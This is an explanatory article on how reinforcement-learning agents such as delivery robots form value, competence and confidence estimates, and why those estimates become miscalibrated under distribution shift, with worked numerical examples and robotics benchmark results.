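# How reinforcement-learning agents judge their own competence, and why that judgement fails in unfamiliar situations

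## Rewards, returns, confidence and reliability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots and, since about 2022, to tune the language models behind chatbots. Many of these programs also predict how well they will do next. The predictions come from experience in training, and they can be accurate there but so wrong elsewhere that a program predicts near-certain success where it almost always fails.

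A robot that carries parcels through an office building can illustrate the basic terms. The *agent* is the software that makes the robot's decisions. The *environment* is what the agent has to deal with, here corridors, doors, lifts and people. The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, such as its position, the parcels it still carries and its remaining battery charge. An *action* is a single choice, such as turning left or calling the lift, and the *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish. In this example, the robot starts each episode in the mailroom with five parcels and has 300 steps to deliver them. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action, which is 1 when the robot hands over a parcel and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode,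 so an episode with four deliveries has a return of 4.

Designers often discount later rewards, which means that a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step t as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a 15-step trip counts for 0.86, and at the end of a 17-step trip for 0.84. Discounting therefore pushes the agent towards faster routes. It also means that a return is no longer a plain count of parcels.

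### What the reward figures measure

People use the word "reward" loosely for several different quantities, and an evaluator who confuses them can badly misjudge an agent.

| Quantity | Definition | What an evaluator can learn from it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | The reward after one action, or the mean over many steps | How quickly the robot earns reward | Whether a step that earned 0 was progress or a mistake |
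| Return per episode | The sum of rewards in one round | How that round went | How much of the result was luck |
| Average return | The mean return over many rounds | The typical result | How results spread around the mean |
| Success rate | The share of rounds that meet a fixed standard | How often the robot does the whole job | How near the failures came, and where they happened |
| Advantage | The expected return after an action, minus the expected return from the state | Whether the action beat the robot's usual behaviour | Whether the robot is any good |

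Reward per step is weak evidence of competence in this example, because almost every step earns 0 whether the robot is driving towards the recipient or away. The average over a long period is more useful, and Murphy notes that it replaces the summed return in tasks that never end. But the average measures how quickly the robot earns reward, so a robot that serves the nearby offices quickly and neglects the top floor can have a high average.

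Two agents with the same average return can also have different success rates. Suppose one robot delivers four of its five parcels in every round, while another delivers all five in 80% of rounds and none in the rest. If each delivered parcel earns a reward of 1, both have an average return of 4. If success means delivering all five parcels, their success rates are 0% and 80%. If it means delivering at least four, the rates are 100% and 80%, which reverses the ranking.

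When a reward combines several goals, the return may be a poor measure of success. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving doughnut truck that has to reach its customer before a motorcycle gang intercepts it. The paper's illustrative reward is −100 for each step on the road, −1000 if the gang catches the truck and +1000 on arrival. Without discounting, and assuming that capture ends the trip, a truck that arrives after 22 steps has a return of −1200, while a truck caught after one step has a return of −1100. The failed trip scores higher because the reward penalises every step, so nobody could work out the truck's success rate from its average return alone.

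Advantage needs a little more notation. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a paper on training robot models by reinforcement learning, gives the standard definitions. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

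If the robot at the lift can expect 3.2 more deliveries on average, and 3.5 if it takes the stairs ramp instead of waiting, the ramp has an advantage of 0.3. Advantage is useful for learning because it identifies the choices worth repeating. It is almost useless as a measure of competence, because the average advantage over the actions the policy would choose in any state is exactly zero, however good or bad the robot is.

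All five figures also omit whatever the designer left out of the reward. The delivery robot earns 1 whether the parcel it delivers is crushed or intact. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish what an agent achieves from how it achieves it, and list damaged doughnuts, police tickets and complaints among the outcomes an owner might care about.

### Three forms of self-evaluation

The figures in the table describe behaviour, mostly after it has happened. An agent's evaluation of itself is a prediction, and it takes three forms that later research often treats as interchangeable.

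A *value estimate* is the agent's learned prediction of the return it will get from a state, or from an action in a state. In many systems, one network, the *critic*, produces value estimates and another, the *actor*, chooses actions. A value estimate is in units of reward, so it is rarely a probability of success. If the robot has a single parcel to deliver and a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 0.43 could mean that it has an even chance of delivering the parcel in 15 steps, or that it is certain to deliver it in 84 steps.

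A *competence estimate* is a prediction of how likely the agent is to complete a given task to a given standard. Israelsen and colleagues insist on specifying both the standard and the context, including the road network, weather, sensors and hardware. Without these details, there is no definite answer to whether the agent can do the task. A dispatcher, an engineer or the agent itself may make the estimate.

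*Can you do this?* (2020), a paper on self-assessment in robots, describes one way to build such an estimate. When the plan is a simple sequence of actions, the robot multiplies their success probabilities. If the delivery robot has a 95% chance of delivering each parcel, its chance of delivering all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This calculation assumes that the deliveries are independent. If a weak battery threatens all five, the true chance may be quite different.

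*Confidence* is the probability of success that an agent states, or that an observer reads from its internal numbers. These two can disagree in the same agent, because a language model can write "90% sure" without basing the figure on a critic or a record of past attempts. A value estimate of 4.1 parcels is compatible with a 60% chance of delivering all five, since most of the other rounds may fall short by only a parcel or two. If the agent also states 95% confidence in delivering all five, at least one of the two probabilities must be wrong.

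All three are forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a basic loop in which the agent observes a state, chooses an action, and only then receives the reward and the next state. When it chooses, the agent has only a prediction of the reward, based on rewards that followed earlier actions in other states.

An agent can keep forecasting its performance after a task begins. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, tested a method that runs during a simulated delivery. A fast statistical test compares the robot's observations with the predictions of its own model, and the result determines when the robot should reassess its chances. The new assessment is a forecast for the rest of the trip. Nobody can check the outcome against the standard until the trip is over, and an assessment made then is a record of what happened.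 That record can inform the next forecast if the next trip is similar.

Much of the difficulty comes from that proviso. A neural network returns a number for any input of the right format, even an image of a corridor unlike any in its training, and there is no way to tell from the number alone how much experience it is based on.

### Reliability belongs to an agent and a set of situations

*Reliability* is the rate at which an agent succeeds in a specified set of situations. Engineers have long defined the term relative to specified conditions. The US standards agency NIST cites an international standard that defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

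Suppose the delivery robot is trained in Building A, where it completes 95% of its rounds. The company then sends it to Building B, which has glass doors and a different lift, and there it completes 30%. Its overall reliability depends on how often it works in each building. If nine rounds in ten take place in Building A, its overall success rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%. If the rounds are split evenly, it is 62.5%. A robot that reports 95% confidence everywhere is well *calibrated* in Building A, meaning that its confidence matches its observed success rate, but its confidence is 65 percentage points too high in Building B.

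Gaps of this size occur in practice. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. It changed one thing at a time in the simulated household tasks of an existing benchmark, LIBERO. UniVLA's success rate was 95.2% on the original tasks, 80.0% with new background textures, 50.3% with the arm starting in a different pose, and 4.3% with a changed camera view. Most of the ten models learned chiefly by imitating demonstrations, but RIPT-VLA, which had further training by reinforcement learning, also fell from 97.5% on the original tasks to 58.3% with the changed camera view and 36.7% with the new starting pose.

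Changed conditions can also change how models rank. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, the model AVA-VLA has a higher success rate than CogACT on unmodified tasks (95.00% to 94.00%) but a lower one under disturbances (49.67% to 58.33%). These figures measure only success, so separate measurements are needed to tell whether a model's own forecasts fall along with it.

Even within one set of situations, accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They use "reliability" more broadly than the definition above, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in this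 broader kind of reliability.

They measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate p for that task, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A robot that always succeeds on four floors and always fails on the fifth has a success rate of 80% and a consistency of 1. A robot that fails one time in five on every floor also succeeds 80% of the time, but its consistency is 0.36. The first robot's owner can avoid its failures by keeping it off the fifth floor.

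### Distribution shift and two kinds of uncertainty

The move from Building A to Building B is a *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. A situation is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if training barely covered it or didn't cover it at all. For example, a glass door is out-of-distribution for a robot that has only seen wooden ones.

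Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a forecast. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of experience, so more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the environment and would remain even with more data.

The freight lift in Building B can illustrate both kinds of uncertainty, using a simple model of learning from successes and failures that Murphy describes. The robot starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, its best estimate is (1 + s) / (2 + s + f). Two successes in two trips give an estimate of 75%, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. That uncertainty is epistemic, and a few dozen more trips would shrink it. After 150 successes in 200 trips, the estimate is again about 75%, but the standard deviation is about 3 points. The robot still cannot predict whether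 the next trip will be one of the quarter that fail because somebody is holding the doors upstairs. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

If the robot reported only "75%", its owner couldn't tell these cases apart. In the first, the sensible response is to gather more data or proceed with care. In the second, more data would reveal little about the lift, and the owner has to decide whether a one-in-four failure rate is tolerable. The line between the two cases depends on what the robot can sense. With a camera on the upper landing, it could predict some of what is now chance.

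### Unfamiliar is different from hard

A task is *unfamiliar* when the agent has little experience with it, and *hard* when success is rare or takes great skill even with plenty of experience. If a fire door in Building A jams on half of all attempts, it is hard but familiar to a robot that has tried it a thousand times, and the robot should forecast about a 50% chance of success. An unfamiliar task need not be hard. Israelsen and colleagues observe that a truck that can deliver doughnuts can probably deliver bread or medical supplies just as well in similar circumstances, because the new cargo doesn't change how hard the driving is.

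It matters whether a task is hard or unfamiliar, because the two make an agent's forecasts of how well it will do go wrong in different ways. When a task is hard but familiar, the training record includes the agent's failures, which can lower the forecast. The record has no failures on an unfamiliar task, so the forecast can stay as high as successes on similar-looking tasks have made it.

Published results often mix the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one robot model succeeded in 96.75% of the standard LIBERO tasks overall and 92.00% of those in the Long suite, which need longer sequences of movements. The lower score on the Long suite reflects the difficulty of tasks that were still familiar. On more than 10,000 altered versions of the tasks, without further training, the same model succeeded in 80.03%, with 94.92% under changed lighting and 60.77%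 with changed starting positions of the robot. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole fall to 60.77%. *RoboSeed* cautions that the categories of change differ in difficulty, and an awkward starting position might trouble even a robot that had practised from it. Results under occlusion, where something hides part of the scene, are even more ambiguous. In *LIBERO-MOR* the models kept on average only 32.70% of their normal success rate under occlusion, but hiding an object makes the task harder for any policy, however broad its training.

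Fei and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, in which they changed the requested object and left the scene alone. The original instruction was to pick up the alphabet soup, and the new one was to pick up the tomato sauce. Grasping a different grocery item nearby is hardly more difficult, but success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to keep reaching for the original object. The pairing of scene and instruction had changed, and the models had apparently learned to act on the scene alone.

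When it is unclear whether an agent is failing because the conditions are unfamiliar or because the task is hard, more training can help distinguish the two. If the agent's success rate recovers after it practises in the new conditions, unfamiliarity was mostly to blame. If the rate stays low after ample practice, the task is hard, at least for that kind of agent. Few benchmarks include this comparison, so the drop in success under changed conditions is usually only an upper limit on the drop caused by unfamiliarity.

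## How rewards become a prediction of future success

Before a delivery robot's first trip, its value estimates are meaningless. The designer may have set them all to 0, or they may come from the random starting weights of a neural network. During training, most methods repeatedly move each estimate a fraction of the way towards a target, and they differ mainly in the target they use.

Suppose the robot carries a single parcel in each episode and, as before, earns 1 for delivering it. The most obvious target is the return that actually followed, and *Monte Carlo* methods use exactly that. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the update as

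V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α[G_t − V(s_t)]

where s_t is the state at step t, V(s_t) is the value estimate for that state, and G_t is the return from step t to the end of the episode. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old estimate. The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If the robot values the lift lobby at 0.60 and α is 0.1, a delivery raises the estimate to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64, and a failure lowers it to 0.54. Either way, the robot has to finish the episode first, because nobody knows G_t until then.

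### Learning a prediction from a later prediction

*Temporal-difference* (TD) methods don't wait for the outcome. After a single step, the simplest of them makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s') − V(s)]

In this formula, s is the state the agent has just left, s' is the state it has reached, r is the reward it received on the way, and γ is the discount factor. The target, r + γV(s'), is one real reward plus the agent's own estimate of the rewards still to come. The quantity in square brackets is the *TD error*. If the robot goes from the lobby, valued at 0.60, into a lift valued at 0.80, with no reward and no discounting, the lobby's estimate rises to 0.62 before the delivery has succeeded or failed.

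When an agent learns a prediction from a later prediction, researchers call this *bootstrapping*. It works because no rewards follow the last step of an episode. The value after that step is 0 by definition, so the agent can learn its last estimate from the reward alone. It then uses that estimate to learn the one before it, and so on back to the start.

The chapter's example is a drive home from work, in which the value is the number of minutes remaining and the "reward" is the time spent on each leg. When leaving the motorway, the driver expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a lorry, the driver expects another 10. The trip from the motorway exit ends up taking 23 minutes. With a learning rate of 0.5, the Monte Carlo update moves the estimate at the exit halfway from 15 to 23, which is 19. The TD update moves it halfway from 15 to 20 (the 10 minutes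 already spent plus the 10 still expected), which is 17.5. The driver can make the TD update before getting home, but it includes the driver's underestimate of the time left when stuck behind the lorry.

Learning from an estimate can also be an advantage. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988), which gave the first formal results on these methods, describes a player who reaches an unfamiliar position in a board game. The next position is one the player knows well and loses from 90% of the time, but this game ends in a win. A method that learns from outcomes would rate the new position as a winning one, because that win is the only result recorded for it. A TD method would move its estimate towards a 10% chance of winning, which is more sensible because the win came from luck later in the game. Sutton notes that the TD estimate would be too low if the player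 always won from the bad position after reaching it from the new one.

Sutton compared the methods on a random walk along a row of seven squares. Each walk started in the middle and stopped at either end, and the methods had to predict, from each square, the chance of stopping at the right-hand end. There were 100 training sets of only 10 walks each, and each method went through each set repeatedly until its estimates settled. One-step TD had the smallest average error against the true probabilities, and the method that learned from final outcomes had the largest. The outcome-based method fitted the 10 walks in each set as closely as possible, including their chance variation, which made its predictions less accurate.

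### How slowly a wrong estimate falls

Suppose the robot's final step, handing the parcel over at a reception desk, has a value of 0.90 because nine handovers in ten have succeeded. The company then replaces the desk with a locked hatch, and every attempt earns 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first failure lowers the estimate to 0.90 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.81. Each further failure removes a tenth of the remaining value. The last column of the table shows the value of the state one step earlier, which also starts at 0.90 and is learned by one-step TD.

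| Failures in a row | Value of the final step | Value one step earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.891 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.853 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.827 |
| 6 | 0.478 | 0.797 |

The final step's value takes six failures to drop below 0.5 and 21 to drop below 0.1. The earlier state's value falls more slowly, taking 15 failures to drop below 0.5. It doesn't change after the first failure, because the final step still had a value of 0.90 when the robot reached it. A Monte Carlo update would lower both values at the same pace, since it would move both toward the same return of 0. Sutton noted that one-step TD is slow to pass information back along a sequence, and proposed TD(λ), a family of methods that also apply part of each error to earlier states.

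A higher learning rate would help here. With α = 0.5, a single failure would lower the final step's value to 0.45. But one failed handover at the old desk would lower it just as much, even though the robot still succeeds there nine times in ten. If outcomes there are independent, the estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points when α is 0.1 and about 17 when α is 0.5. A low learning rate therefore keeps forecasts steady in familiar conditions but delays their correction in new ones.

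All of this assumes that the robot keeps learning. Engineers often freeze a network's weights before deployment so that the system in use is the one they tested. No update then runs, so the value at the hatch stays at 0.90 however many times the robot fails. Even a robot that could learn may have no reward to learn from. A simulator records whether each parcel arrived, but in a real office somebody would have to report it.

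### When a value is a probability of success

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, the return G is either 1 or 0. If p is the probability of success from state s under the current policy, the expected return is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. A state's true value is its expected return, so here it equals the probability of success.

A learned estimate approaches the same number if training minimises squared error. For an estimate v, the expected squared error is

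E[(v − G)²] = p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest when v = p. In a state with a 70% chance of success, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 both have an expected squared error of 0.25, while a forecast of 0.7 has an error of 0.21, all of it from aleatoric uncertainty. By the same argument, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error for any return is the *conditional mean*, the average return given the state.

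The Monte Carlo update is a small step in the direction that reduces (v − G)². Sutton proved that one-step TD also reaches the right values on average in a fixed random process, if the learning rate is small enough and the inputs let a linear model give each state its own value.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, linked this result to calibration. They define the sequential Brier score for forecasts made during an episode as the mean squared difference between the forecast at a given step and the eventual outcome of 0 or 1. They prove that, for such outcomes, the policy's value function has the best expected score, and they use TD learning to calibrate success forecasts for robot models. Their theorem also covers rewards that arrive during the episode, in which case the best forecast of the total is the reward collected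 so far plus the value of what remains. If a robot has delivered three of five parcels and the expected number of further deliveries is 1.6, the best forecast of its total is 4.6.

*Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning robot system for folding clothes. The robot earns rewards at checkpoints, arranged so that the total for an episode is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The value of a state is therefore the probability of success minus the reward already collected, which makes it easy to misread as the robot's confidence. If the robot has collected 0.6 and the value is 0.3, its chance of success is 90%, not 30%.

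Discounting rewards or penalising each step also means that the value no longer equals the probability of success. In *π*0.6* (2025), a robot model that learns from its own attempts receives −1 for each ordinary step, 0 on the final step of a success and a large penalty on the final step of a failure. The value is meant to represent minus the number of steps left. If the penalty were 1000, a value of −60 could mean certain success in 60 steps, or a 4% chance of failure with 20 steps to go.

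*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) separates the two quantities by giving the critic two outputs. The first is the probability of success, which the critic learns from both successes and failures. The second is the number of steps to success, which it learns only from successful episodes. A state from which the robot succeeds once in a hundred attempts could score very well on the second output if that one success was quick. The first output uses a different error formula, cross-entropy, which also has its minimum at the true probability.

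### What the result requires

The derivation describes the best possible forecast for one policy in one environment, and assumes enough data to find that forecast and a model flexible enough to represent it. Any of these conditions may fail to hold for a real critic.

If a robot explores during training by taking occasional random turns, its value estimates account for the resulting accidents. Those estimates may be too low once the random turns stop. The policy also keeps changing during training, so the critic is always learning about slightly outdated behaviour.

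*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared a critic with a separately trained model of success probability. The critic was part of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and used 0/1 rewards without discounting, so it too was meant to predict the probability of success. PPO struggled to improve on the 0/1 rewards and eventually got worse, but it improved steadily when the separate model supplied the rewards. The paper concludes that the separate model estimates success more accurately. The learning curves are only indirect evidence for this, because more frequent rewards can help an agent learn even if they are no more accurate. Still, the right target clearly wasn't enough to make the critic's training succeed.

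A change of environment alters p but not the network's weights. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues moved a success predictor from a simulated benchmark to a different robot's environment, the predictor was little better than chance at ranking successes above failures.

The robot has little data about states it has rarely visited. If it has passed through a corridor twice and delivered the parcel both times, the estimated probability of success that best fits those two trips is 1.0, whatever the true probability is.

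Flexibility depends partly on what the robot can sense. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time when the lift works and 30% when the lift is broken, and its camera can't tell the two apart. If the lift works on three visits out of four, the best single estimate is 0.75, which is correct on average but too low when the lift works and too high when it is broken. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) proposes a test that groups states with similar predicted values and checks whether those predictions match the group's average target, which is the next reward plus the value of the next state. The paper's correction replaces each predicted value with a better one, for example by changing every 0.8 to 0.7. The paper shows that the information in the original predictions and gaps in the data limit the correction's benefit. The lobby's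 0.75 would pass the test, and the correction would leave it unchanged.

An agent's success in training is weak evidence that its critic's estimates are accurate, because the agent can choose well as long as the critic ranks the options correctly. A critic whose estimates are all 20 points too high can still rank every state correctly, even though those estimates are wrong as probabilities. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a paper on language-model agents doing long tasks, analyses a training signal computed from a critic's imperfect forecast of success. It proves that the signal ranks two actions correctly on average if their true chances of success differ by more than a margin set by the critic's error.

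### States the agent never visited

Training minimises an average over the states the agent visited. For a network with weights w, the average squared error in its values is

error(w) = Σ_s μ(s)[V_w(s) − V^π(s)]²

where V_w(s) is the network's estimate, V^π(s) is the true value under policy π, and μ(s) is the share of training steps spent in state s. If the robot never visited a state, μ(s) is 0 and that state adds nothing to the error, whatever number the network returns there. Rare states add very little. An estimate that is wrong by 0.5 in 1% of steps adds 0.0025, the same as an error of 0.05 everywhere. Sutton's convergence proof has the same limit, since it discards any state that the process has no chance of visiting.

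If the agent stores its values in a table, an unvisited state keeps its starting value, and an engineer can find such states by counting visits. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so every update also changes its estimates for other states, including ones the robot has never seen. Designers want this, because a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice and therefore needs estimates for new ones. But the training error doesn't measure how accurate those estimates are.

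Suppose a model predicts a robot's chance of completing a trip from distance alone. Trips in Building A are between 10 and 50 metres long, and the success rate falls evenly from 98% for the shortest to 94% for the longest. The line V = 0.99 − 0.001 × distance fits these results perfectly and predicts 0.79 for a 200-metre trip in a larger building. If the robot's battery runs out at 150 metres, the true probability is 0. Another model could follow the same line up to 150 metres and return 0 beyond it. Its training error would be exactly the same, so the recorded trips give no basis for choosing between the two models at 200 metres. A different model might just as easily give an estimate that is too low there, but an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions whose estimates are too high.

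## How a record of past results becomes an estimate of competence

A critic gives a separate value for every state, but an owner deciding whether to use a robot usually wants one figure for the whole job. The simplest such figure is the success rate in past episodes, with an interval to allow for luck. Suppose the delivery robot has completed 950 of its 1,000 training rounds. Its success rate p̂ is 95%, and the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is

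[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of episodes and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result runs from about 93.5% to 96.2%.

The company then puts the robot to work, and 20% of its tasks turn out to be of a new kind, at which it succeeds only 30% of the time. If it still succeeds at 95% of the familiar tasks, its true success rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%, far below the interval. More training episodes wouldn't correct the estimate. With 95,000 successes in 100,000 episodes, the interval would shrink to between 94.9% and 95.1%, which still excludes 82%. The formula allows for chance variation among tasks like those in training, but not for tasks of another kind.

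The owner would learn more from twenty attempts at the new kind of task. If six succeeded, the Wilson interval for those tasks would be 15% to 52%, and the overall reliability would be between about 79% and 86%, treating the 95% as exact. To do this, the owner has to know that the new tasks exist and roughly how common they will be.

Many robots have much shorter records. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants judged whether a robot could put a drink can in a basket. They learned that it had succeeded in seven of ten attempts at a similar task, moving an aubergine from a sink to a pot. With so few attempts, the true success rate even for the aubergine task could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%, and there is no formula for calculating how well that record predicts success with the can.

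### Five factors in one estimate

A success rate doesn't show why a robot succeeds or fails. Israelsen and colleagues developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework that splits the estimate of competence into five factors. It applies mainly to agents that plan with a *world model*, a program that predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action.

| Factor | Question | Main inputs |
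|---|---|---|
| User intent | Does the agent's version of the task match what the user wants? | The user's instructions and preferences, and the reward function |
| Model and data validity | Does the world model match reality? | Predicted and observed states |
| Solver quality | How good is the agent's policy, given that model? | Simulated returns from the agent's planning method and from a trusted one |
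| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results good enough? | Simulated results and a minimum acceptable result |
| Past experience | How have real attempts at similar tasks gone? | Records from this agent and others |

Israelsen and colleagues built working versions of only two factors, outcome assessment and solver quality. For outcome assessment, the agent simulates the task many times and compares each return with a minimum that the user sets. Let U be the average amount by which returns exceed the minimum, counting runs that fall short as 0. Let L be the average shortfall, counting runs that meet the minimum as 0. In its basic form, the score is

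score = (U − L) / (U + L)

which ranges from −1 to 1.

The robot from earlier delivers all five parcels in 80% of rounds and none in the rest. If the minimum is four parcels, U is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and L is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the score is 0. If the minimum is two, U is 2.4, L is 0.4, and the score is 0.71. The robot meets both minimums in 80% of rounds, but the scores differ because they also depend on how far each result is from the minimum. The score is therefore not a probability of success. Israelsen and colleagues also describe a version that ignores distance. Its score is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of meeting the minimum, so here it is 0.6 for both minimums.

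The difference can change the words a robot uses to report its confidence. The robot in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) ran 100 simulations per task and reported "fair" confidence for scores between −0.25 and 0.25, and "good" confidence for scores from 0.25 to 0.75. On that scale, the parcel robot would report fair confidence with the four-parcel minimum and good confidence with the two-parcel minimum.

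The minimum has to come from outside the agent, because the size of a return has no fixed meaning. A designer could multiply every reward by ten without changing which policy is best. In the doughnut-truck example, arrival adds 1000 to the return and each step subtracts 100, so a minimum return of 0 requires the truck to arrive within ten steps without being caught.

Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of the truck on one road map with an optimal policy and a minimum of 0. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, and the score was negative. Because the policy was optimal, the low score reflected a hard task. On an easier map, with several escape routes, the score was much higher, but it fell to −1 when the truck followed a policy whose calculation had stopped too early. The forecast of failure was right both times, but you couldn't tell from the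 outcome score alone whether the map was hard or the policy was bad.

Solver quality can distinguish the two. It compares the agent's simulated returns with those of a slower, trusted planning method. The score is 1 when the returns match, falls towards 0 when the agent's are much worse, and rises towards 2 when they are much better. Running the trusted method on every new task would take too long, so Israelsen and colleagues trained neural networks on 341 random road maps to predict its returns.

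A separate test without those networks compared planners that looked different numbers of moves ahead. On a map with 13 junctions, planners that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted planner, which looked 9 ahead. On a map with 45 junctions, the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, and planners that looked 7 or 10 ahead did far worse. Oddly, a planner that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83 on the larger map. Planners that looked slightly further ahead may have done worse because they kept the truck waiting to avoid the gang and lost points for each step.

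Scores like these can help people decide when to rely on a robot. Israelsen and colleagues cite a study in which 255 online participants authorised or cancelled simulated deliveries. Those who saw both the outcome and solver scores completed more deliveries on average than the other groups. The result shows that the scores were useful, though it doesn't establish that they were calibrated.

*Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) presents a simple estimate of competence based on past experience, one of the factors that FaMSeC leaves open. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the robot finds the distance d between the current image and the nearest one in its memory. The probability that the robot knows the place is exp(−d²/S²), where the constant S sets how quickly the probability falls as d grows. If the probability is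 too low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there. Otherwise, it reuses the answer for the nearest place it remembers.

The method was tried on images from a robot that drove through an office building looking for people. It asked for help in a corridor, where people stood in plain view, and again in a laboratory, where furniture hid them. On a second pass, it recognised both places and needed no help. This was a demonstration on one route, so it gives no error rate. The method also assumes that places that look alike are equally difficult, which would be wrong for two identical-looking corridors if only one had a slippery floor.

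### Redoing the forecast during a task

A forecast made before a trip can go out of date when conditions change. Conlon and colleagues' method reassesses a robot's chances during a delivery, using a *surprise index* to decide when to redo the forecast. Before setting off, the robot simulates the trip and stores its predicted state at each step. During the trip, it calculates the index, which is the total probability that its model gave to observations less likely than the actual one. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 20 metres along a corridor, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The index is 0.32 if the robot is at 19 metres and 0.003 if it is at 17 metres. When the index for any monitored quantity drops below a threshold, such as 0.05, the robot simulates the rest of the trip from its present state and replaces its forecast.

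In their 2023 simulation, an agent chose between three destinations on a grid with craters, which could disable it, and dust, which made its movements less predictable. The agent made 100 delivery attempts in each condition. When the map stayed the same, reassessing made no difference to the number of deliveries over a single forecast at the start, and both methods beat choosing a destination at random. When the obstacles moved after ten steps, reassessing beat both alternatives. A second experiment added and removed obstacles during the trip. The agent's confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier, so reassessing can correct forecasts that are too low as well as too high.

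Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, tested the trigger on a real wheeled robot, with 20 runs in each condition. Sandbags lay across its path. When the robot's model included them, the index averaged 0.91 over a run. When the model left them out, it averaged 0.60, and when a box unexpectedly blocked the path, it averaged 0.26. In simulation, the corresponding averages were 0.88, 0.16 and 0.08. Each check took about 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment took 46 seconds, so running the check first saved a great deal of computing.

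They also tried seven thresholds in simulation. Higher thresholds triggered more reassessments, which took more computing time but made the forecasts more accurate, as measured by how closely they matched the forecasts the same simulator produced when it ran at every step. The experiment doesn't show how often a robot with 80% confidence reached its goal.

Unlike many failure detectors for robots, the trigger needs no recorded examples of failure. But it responds only to the quantities the designer chose to monitor, which in this test were the robot's coordinates. If the hatch at the delivery robot's destination is locked, the robot's position will still match the predictions all the way there, so the forecast will stay high until the robot arrives.

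### Errors in the world model

A robot redoes its forecast by simulating the trip again in its own world model. It can add an obstacle it has just seen, but any undetected error in the model will also affect the new forecast. Suppose the model puts the risk of getting stuck at 0.1% per step, and the true risk is 0.3%. For a trip of 100 steps, the forecast is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, while the true chance of success is 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 74%. Ten thousand simulated trips would give a narrow interval around 90%, just as extra training episodes gave a narrow interval around 95%.

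The 2023 delivery experiment largely avoided this problem because the agent's model had an exact copy of the environment's rules of movement, which a robot outside a simulation would not have. Only the model's map of obstacles could be wrong.

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, measured how much the choice of world model matters. They trained three kinds of neural network to predict the movements of a simulated arm that pushes a ball to a target, then used each network to forecast success from 1,000 starting conditions. The best model's forecasts had a Brier score (mean squared error, so lower is better) of 0.088, and the other two scored 0.162 and 0.199. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

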